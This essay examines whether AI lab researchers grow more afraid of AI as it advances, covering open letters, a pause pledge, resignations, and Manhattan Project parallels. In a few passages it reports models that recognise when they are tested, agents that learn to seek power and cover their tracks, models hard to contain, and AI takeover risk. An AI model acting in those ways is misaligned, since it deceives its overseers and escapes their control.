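The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, in October 2025, went much further than the six-month pause by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

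Anyone could sign, and the Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio signed early, along with politicians, religious leaders and celebrities. No government adopted the ban. The signature count is some evidence of public opinion but almost none of what capability researchers think, since they can only have been a small share of the signers.

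### July 2026: the means to slow down

Only employees of companies building frontier AI could sign "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wanted the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. A smaller letter in 2024 had asked labs to let their staff warn the public.

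The signers wanted the option of a pause, with a third party able to check that every company was keeping to it, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying that "they don't want a pause".

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by early August, so most signers had joined on or before the day of publication. If one person's signature persuaded the next, it happened mainly in private conversations or in the first few hours.

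The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signers at each company by the number of employees it had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The share for DeepMind is too high, because some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google. All three shares may be too low for researchers, since the employee totals include sales, legal and office staff.

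The share of signers who work on capabilities would be more useful, but the list doesn't have enough detail to work it out. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a copy from the first evening, with 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Many entries give only an employer, or the title "Member of Technical Staff", which covers both capability and safety work. The list also includes people outside research, such as a recruiter and an account executive.

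Some of the most senior capability researchers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the smaller lab Thinking Machines, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. At least five OpenAI signers gave their job as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Sutskever, who was by then running his own lab, also signed, and he had previously signed the 2015 letter and the extinction statement.

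Seventy people added comments, and a few of these provide evidence that the signatures alone don't. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. OpenAI's Geoff Penington is a clear example of a researcher growing uneasy about his own success. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he said he used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "I kind of wish it was harder".

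Others who commented were calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta who had signed the extinction statement, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" but wanted the tools for it in case they were needed.

OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only the week before the letter, and one commenter cited it as a clear warning. The timing makes it impossible to tell how much of the response came from new alarm and how much from older doubts that the letter gave people a chance to express. But two commenters described the letter in terms that fit Kuran's account. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Jeff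 Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in the rival labs, and in China and the United States, saw that all the others also wanted to slow down.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but governments were harder to persuade. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, when several chief executives called for an actual slowdown in September, President Trump refused because he wanted to keep America's lead over China, and Beijing accused the executives of "fearmongering". Fears of catastrophe had still put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing, and Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*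 (2026) warned that China would reject any deal that kept it permanently in second place. By then, the September warnings had probably done at least as much as the July letter to keep attention on the issue.

### What people will put their names to

Signatories asked for more research in 2015, a pause in 2023, a ban in 2025, and help building the means to slow down in 2026. Their requests did not simply become bolder as AI advanced. The two boldest, the pause and the ban, were in statements that anyone could sign but the leaders of the top labs did not. The statements signed by the most senior lab staff made either a strong claim with no particular remedy, as in May 2023, or a moderate claim with a modest request, as in July 2026.

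One would expect this if organisers choose their words to get the signatures they want. In Granovetter's terms, a milder request lowers everybody's threshold. thezvi admires the 2026 letter for saying about as much as it could without losing important names, and thinks many of them would not have signed if it had used the word "stop". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, was glad of the letter but called it "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could greatly improve people's commutes.

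Soares may be right that many signers privately believe something much stronger than what they signed. If so, the letter is a mild case of preference falsification, because it shows that they are worried but not how much. More than a thousand lab employees signed in 2026, and far fewer had signed anything similar in 2023. The two numbers are hard to compare, though, because nobody offered lab employees the 2026 text in 2023, and the labs now employ far more people.

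The anonymous entries provide some separate evidence of reluctance. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, even though the letter was cautious and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it. Some may have been more worried about online abuse than about trouble at work, but in either case they thought that being seen to agree would harm them in some way.

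### A promise to stop if others do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online for comment, proposes a contract in which each researcher would promise to stop capability work for a set number of months if a minimum number of employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, strike, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish running totals for each lab, with the labs' names disguised, and would keep the signers' names secret unless every lab reached the minimum.

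The pledge would solve the problem of Granovetter's second crowd, in which nobody was willing to be the second rioter. Exactly 50 people in that crowd have thresholds of 49 or less, so each of them would act if the other 49 did. If they could secretly promise to act once there were 50 promises, they would all sign and then act together, without anyone having to go first. The remaining 50 would follow one by one. Even if the condition was never met, the totals would show how many people were prepared to give something up, which an ordinary letter doesn't.

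The proposal's most difficult requirement is that every lab take part. It lists seven, including xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the least willing staff would decide the outcome for everyone. xAI was missing from "Pacing the Frontier", which asked much less of people. Dropping the reluctant labs would make the requirement easier to meet but the pause less useful. One commenter estimated that labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause without them would mostly let them take the lead.

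Signers would also risk their jobs, and those on some US work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they were dismissed. The proposal has no safe way to check that someone works at a lab without the employer finding out. It was inspired by biologists who agreed not to create mirror-image life, and the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing is an older precedent, but those scientists were not giving up their employers' main product.

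Lab staff have threatened to quit together before. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter saying they might resign unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. He was back within days. But Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. A reader commenting on thezvi's post concluded that staff letters work when they pressure management. He expected one aimed at Washington to do no better than the physicists' petitions over the atomic bomb.

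The pledge may also become less effective over time. If models take over more of the research, as Joseph says is happening at Anthropic, a walkout by the human researchers will slow the work less each year.

### Marketing, lobbying and sincerity

Critics explain AI companies' warnings about AI more simply, as self-interest. Saying that a product might end the world can make it sound worth investing in, and rules written with the leading labs' help could burden smaller rivals. John Strand, who runs a security company, told TechRadar that until September he had been inclined to see calls for a slowdown as "purely performative".

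The best evidence for the objection is how the companies respond when legislators propose binding rules. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts in several states, including Massachusetts, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, says he wants outside audits, among other safeguards.

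Anthropic's requests can look convenient too. Willison notes that in the same month as the letter, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation may well be a security problem, but it also lets competitors catch up cheaply.

OpenAI says it is working on safeguards no government has required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a signer of the July letter, told Axios that the lack of such a policy was "the big issue". This is a rather weak reply to Bores, since a company can change a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and an outside auditor is useful because the company doesn't control it.

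A better reply defends the researchers more than their employers. Lobbying against audits is hard to square with the idea that OpenAI wants heavy regulation to keep out rivals, because a large company could afford audits more easily than a small one. It fits a company that wants to sound responsible while avoiding rules. That is a serious charge against OpenAI, but it has little bearing on whether an engineer on the pretraining team was sincere when he wrote that he was afraid. The 267 anonymous signers gained no publicity, and the respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave their 5 percent estimate in confidence, years before companies had chatbots to sell.

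Employees do own shares, and they may sincerely believe whatever suits their company. The July letter can't rule this out, because most people risked very little by signing once their leaders had signed. Support for something against their own interests would be more convincing. If OpenAI stopped opposing mandatory audits, or if its staff publicly asked it to, the marketing explanation would be much less plausible.

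## Resignations, and what they do to the opinion left behind

Most of the lab employees who signed the July letter risked little, because their leaders had signed it too. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, and few people do it. The table lists ten people whose departures from leading AI companies have figured in the debate about AI risk.

| Name | Date | Employer | Work | Stated reason, or later warning |
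|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Google | Capability | Wanted to speak freely about the risks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI | Policy | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared AGI |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | OpenAI | Capability, then safety | Gave no reason connected with risk |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI | Safety | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
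| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI | Policy | Wanted to work on AI policy independently |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic | Safety | "The world is in peril" |
| Alex Turner | June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Safety | Warned in September that AI could kill everyone |
| Bilal Chughtai | July 2026 | Google DeepMind | Safety | Warned in September that time might be running out |
| Jacob Coxon | 8 September 2026 | Anthropic | Capability | Labs were "gambling with our lives" |
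| David Robinson | By early October 2026 | OpenAI | Safety | OpenAI's "culture is broken" |

Only Hinton and Coxon were clearly capability researchers when they left. Sutskever is a less clear case because he was OpenAI's chief scientist but also led Superalignment, a team working on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He left after disputes about safety, but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Obsolete's list of 2024 departures also includes John Schulman and Lilian Weng, neither of whom said they were leaving because of the danger. An OpenAI researcher who left the same week as Sharma cited ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), but those concerns may have been unrelated to catastrophe.

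The other seven people in the table worked on safety or policy, so their departures are weak evidence about whether building AI makes people afraid of it. Some objected more to their employer than to the technology. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint about OpenAI's priorities. He then joined Anthropic, and by January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) called Brundage a safety expert, but his job was to advise on policy, and he left mainly to publish more freely.

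Robinson also complained about his employer, but his complaint includes a reason for worry to grow as AI improves. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wants AI labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error and improves its guardrails after something goes wrong. He said this "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He repeated the charge of a broken culture in a radio interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

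### Jacob Coxon's case

According to CTV News, Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he thought was more cautious. That made him a capability researcher, and capability researchers rarely quit while the work is succeeding, the way the physicist Joseph Rotblat quit the atomic bomb project.

Jacob Coxon had encountered the argument for worrying about AI before he trained any models. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that at school in Oxford, about a decade earlier, he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. His years in the labs may have made the idea that AI might be deadly more urgent to him.

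In July he signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Il Sole 24 Ore notes. Six weeks later he resigned because, he wrote on X, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, explains that Anthropic is racing because it expects its rivals to be less responsible, and so thinks it has the best chance of building very powerful AI safely.

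Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might "kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that executives and senior researchers spoke carefully to the press but had expressed fear to him in private. If so, they were engaging in what Kuran called preference falsification. Coxon's account is first-hand, but outsiders can't check who said what.

The charge of irresponsibility rests more on the race than on anything he saw go wrong. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had worked there for only four months. Stanciuc reports that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but not fake.

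He left because of the race combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring the models. He said that models that knew they were being tested used to be science fiction, but were now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But he told CNN that he was less scared of what models could do now than of AI making itself more intelligent. The systems' behaviour and a short timeline both seem to have influenced him, along with a judgement about companies that has little to do with either.

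CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that a researcher who is leaving the industry thinks preventing a global race may eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked other researchers to choose between putting their heads down and calling "for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million and Sharma's had about one million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that Coxon's argument was better than theirs. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, so more people were ready to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also mentions what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people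 meet it. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

### The people who agreed with him

Hubinger replied within an hour and a half of one of Coxon's posts. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10 percent within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's "end of the decade". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low but worried about the superintelligence that might follow once AI systems helped build their own successors.

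Others soon joined in, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from some of them. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI didn't know what odds to give extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher still at Google DeepMind, also backed Coxon. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported Chughtai's warning a few days later.

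Many of these people worked on safety, and Zeteo lists Wang and Wolfe only as "technical staff". The posts show that Coxon was not alone, but they don't show how many capability researchers agreed with him.

Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can oversee AI, said, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Senior staff see more of the newest models and of the company's plans, so this could be an effect of closeness to the work. But in the 2023 ESPAI survey, seniority made little difference. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have presented their company as the more safety-minded one ever since (Huamani, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026), so its longest-serving staff may have been worried when they arrived.

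In the same week, Christiano, who had long expected a gradual and fairly safe transition, explained why he no longer did. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* puts the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He writes that these figures are his best guesses, not the output of a model. They give some idea of what he meant in November by a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years.

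Christiano's argument begins with how quickly AI could advance. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all of the company's AI research within 18 months, and Christiano thinks this could take anywhere from several months to several years. He thinks an intelligence explosion may follow. The first six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

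He also fears that rewarding AI agents for high scores may teach them to seek power and cover their tracks. He had long considered this possible in theory, and thinks the incidents of 2026 show that it is more than a theoretical risk. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and thinks most people could die. Like Coxon, he changed his mind because of a shorter timeline and the behaviour of the systems.

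### The companies' answers

Anthropic did not deny that AI might be catastrophic. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had always been open about "unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development, and it supported a lawful, verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace at which they release powerful models. This answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of racing, since Anthropic could keep all of these promises and still be racing.

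Neither company immediately answered Huamani. Leike had made a similar accusation against OpenAI in 2024. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in reply that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

Some outsiders rejected the alarm, including the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Security experts told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that the incidents already on record warranted tighter oversight, not panic. Their view of those incidents is compatible with Coxon's fear, which was mostly about systems that did not exist yet.

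### What it costs to leave

Anthropic employees must stay for six months before they own their shares, and Coxon left two months short of that. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion, so Coxon probably gave up a lot of money. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness would be unlikely to raise their price.

An act that involves personal sacrifice is better evidence of belief than an easy one because people who don't hold the belief are less likely to do it. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers are seriously worried. If half of the worried researchers and a quarter of the others signed a letter that their bosses had already signed, only 150 of the 325 signers, or 46 percent, would be worried. If 2 percent of the worried researchers but only 0.1 percent of the others would resign in protest, an average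 of 6 worried researchers and 0.7 others would leave, so about 90 percent of those who resigned would be worried.

The percentages are invented, and what people give up by leaving varies. Axios notes that earlier departures over safety came after years of work, when the researchers' shares had presumably vested. Hinton was 75 when he left Google. Leaving can also pay, since a well-known researcher may get a job at a rival or, like Sutskever, raise money for a new company. A resignation is also evidence only of sincerity, so Coxon's loss of his shares makes it more likely that he believes what he wrote, but not that AI is dangerous.

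Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. He may well mean it. But nobody can offer him that trade, so unlike Coxon, whose shares are gone, he has only said what he would do.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he thought he would lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

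Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, had signed the standard agreement, but he first said so publicly when a reader asked him in the comments on his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. Another reader said it also included a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors. Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis that reader relied on, and said he no longer held any OpenAI shares. Whatever the exact terms, silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were not worried.

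In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names. All thirteen asked companies to stop banning criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts, were not enough because much of what worried them was legal.

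California has since given some protection to lab staff who report catastrophic risks, but mainly to those whose job is to assess or manage them. A pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably not qualify. Bot Mutiny, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make other staff more careful about whom they talk to.

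### Leaving or arguing from inside

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when their organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them put off leaving. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics who would have pushed hardest for improvement.

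This may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about half of the staff working on AGI safety had left. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power, but dissolved the team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike left. OpenAI closed Brundage's team when he resigned that October, and disbanded another alignment team in February 2026. Each departure or closure left fewer people who could object from inside.

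In October 2026 Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. People who leave can speak without their employer's approval, and their reputation no longer helps the company. Whether leaving also makes AI safer depends partly on the job. When a capability researcher like Coxon leaves, the work they fear slows down a little, at least until the lab replaces them. The argument for leaving is weaker for a safety researcher like Leike, because the lab may build the same model with less checking.

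Christiano chose to seek change from within OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole company. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that developers could do a great deal to reduce it without waiting for governments. A commenter on his statement quoted an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can stop the release of a model.

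Another commenter objected that most of the risk comes from training models and using them internally, which power over releases would not prevent. A third saw joining the board as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies, and resigned from a group that Christiano belongs to. Christiano's warning was still starker than most of what he had published before, so joining the board has not silenced him, though it may have softened his language.

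Hirschman described this kind of loyalty in organisations that can do great harm to the public. Members can't escape the harm by leaving, and the worse things get, the more convinced they become that they must stay to prevent the worst. If lab researchers reason the same way, growing worry could lead to fewer resignations, and the number who leave would be a poor measure of how worried the rest are.

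A resignation can also encourage other people to speak up. Several of Coxon's former colleagues had apparently held the same opinion for some time but posted it only after he did, as one would expect if each had been waiting for someone else to go first.

### How departures change the average

Suppose that a lab has 100 researchers. Thirty put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and seventy put it at 2 percent, so the average is

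*(30 × 20 + 70 × 2) / 100 = 7.4 percent*

If ten of the worried researchers resign, twenty remain, and the average among those who stay is

*(20 × 20 + 70 × 2) / 90 = 6.0 percent*

The average falls by 1.4 points even though nobody has changed their mind.

The departures could also hide a real increase in worry. If seven of the calm researchers then raised their estimates from 2 to 20 percent, the average would return to exactly 7.4 percent. Surveys before and after the resignations would show the same average, even though a tenth of the calm researchers had become afraid.

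The known resignations, however, are too few to change the average much in labs as large as the actual ones. If a lab has 1,000 researchers with the same mixture of views and ten of the worried ones leave, the average falls only from 7.4 to 7.3 percent. The effect is large only in small groups, such as OpenAI's AGI safety staff in 2024, or if many more people leave quietly.

Hiring probably matters more than resignations. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees" at OpenAI, so most of the people there had arrived since early 2023. Doubling the lab of 100 by hiring only calm people would lower its average to 4.7 percent, while hiring only worried people would raise it to 13.7 percent. The average worry at a company could rise or fall a lot within a couple of years, again without anyone changing their mind.

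### Fear among those who stayed

Reporting by Mills in November 2026 suggests that departures had not drained the labs of worried people. Her sources said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Recent advances had shocked researchers, and the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

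If this describes the staff accurately, it is better evidence that people changed their minds than the resignations are. When people leave over risk, the average level of worry among those who stay falls, so if fear still spreads, some of the remaining staff must have become more worried or new employees must have arrived worried. The timing also suggests that the models' abilities and behaviour were part of the cause, since employees were reacting to systems that few outsiders had seen.

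But the report relies on unnamed sources. Mills had more than two dozen, while the two companies had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn that summer. Some of the sources were outside the companies, and alarmed people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Mills does not say how many sources worked on capabilities, and "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. There is also no earlier report of the same kind to compare it with. The named researchers who spoke up in September make widespread fear more believable, but they also chose to come forward.

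OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Several employees told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and some feared they would choose profit over safety. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's claim that senior people are the most concerned, and with Coxon's account of executives who were frightened in private. The employees may be judging their leaders by what they do, while Marks and Coxon were describing what senior colleagues say away from reporters, so an executive who is afraid but keeps racing would fit both descriptions.

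## Parallels in physics: the atomic bomb and the large colliders

The scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also came close to a goal they had reason to fear. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) explains that by 1944 physicists had little doubt the bomb would work. If getting closer to a goal makes researchers worry more, their unease should have grown as the first test approached in July 1945 and been greatest among those closest to the weapon. Unease did grow, but organised protest came mainly from Chicago, where the main work was over, and hardly at all from Los Alamos, where physicists were putting the bomb together.

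### Szilard's push for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He saw that it might lead to a bomb and assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938, and within weeks Szilard was asking physicists in America and France to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring.

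Szilard saw the danger when the bomb was only an idea, and he became far more active once a discovery brought it closer. This looks like the effect of a shorter timeline, though he mostly feared a German bomb, and that fear led him to help start an American one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a warning that Szilard had helped write. Makhijani (1995), in *"Always" the target?*, finds the same motive among the other refugee physicists, who believed Germany had scientists good enough to build the weapon first. Anthropic's reason for racing, that its rivals would be less careful, is similar.

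### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, also saw in 1939 that a bomb might be possible. According to The Independent, he later said he had tried to forget about it, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease". He joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one.

In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said over dinner at Los Alamos that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, since Soviet soldiers were dying by the thousand to hold back the Germans. Niels Bohr told him that he foresaw an arms race between East and West. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, nearly seven months before the first test.

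Rotblat left because his reason for working on the bomb had gone. The bomb's progress had little to do with his decision, and if anything the slowness of the work influenced him. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls thinking that if the Americans were taking so long, he had never needed to fear that the Germans would be first.

Colleagues gave Rotblat several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to put off the debate until the war was over, because the bomb might save American lives. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these people were a minority with a social conscience and that most scientists were content to let others decide. He had left the laboratory early,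 and he published this personal impression four decades later, in 1985.

Unlike Coxon's departure in 2026, his could not encourage anyone else to speak, because security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. They had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets, and they insisted on his silence even though he showed that the accusation was invented. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

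### The argument in Chicago

Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory had worked out how to produce plutonium for the bomb. By early 1945 they had largely solved their main problems and begun to discuss what would follow. John Simpson, a young physicist there, remembered such conversations from 1944 onward. The Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but they organised seminars anyway.

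In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for the president, warning that an enemy could smuggle bombs into American cities by truck and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard an appointment, but Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then saw James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians easier to deal with.

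In June a committee of seven, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent its own argument to the secretary of war. Its members included Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, whose team had first isolated plutonium. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as they once could, because their success was "fraught with infinitely greater dangers than were all the inventions of the past". It said that everyone familiar with the work lived with a vision of sudden destruction in every major American city. The report is one of the few documents in the record in which capability researchers describe feeling worried before they reached their goal.

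The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan for practical reasons. Other countries knew the basic science, so secrecy would protect America for a few years at most. A larger stockpile would not protect it either, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If leaders thought an agreement was hopeless, America should delay even the demonstration, so that the race would begin later and with a longer American lead. The scientists guessed that rivals would need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

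Franck and colleagues also expected people to find it strange that the scientists who had started the project did not want to use the result. They answered that they had worked so fast because they feared a German bomb, and Germany had surrendered on 8 May.

That July, Farrington Daniels polled scientists at the laboratory for Arthur Compton, who was in charge of it. Each voter put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes:

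| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
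| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Only 23 voters wanted to use the bomb straight away in the most effective manner, and only 19 wanted to rule out using it as a weapon in the war. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague. It could mean an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of an army base, so people who disagreed about killing anyone could have chosen the same option. About two-thirds of the academic staff whom Daniels tried to reach took part, and he left out the nearby Argonne Laboratory. He had no earlier poll to compare with this one, so we cannot tell from it whether opinion had changed as the test approached.

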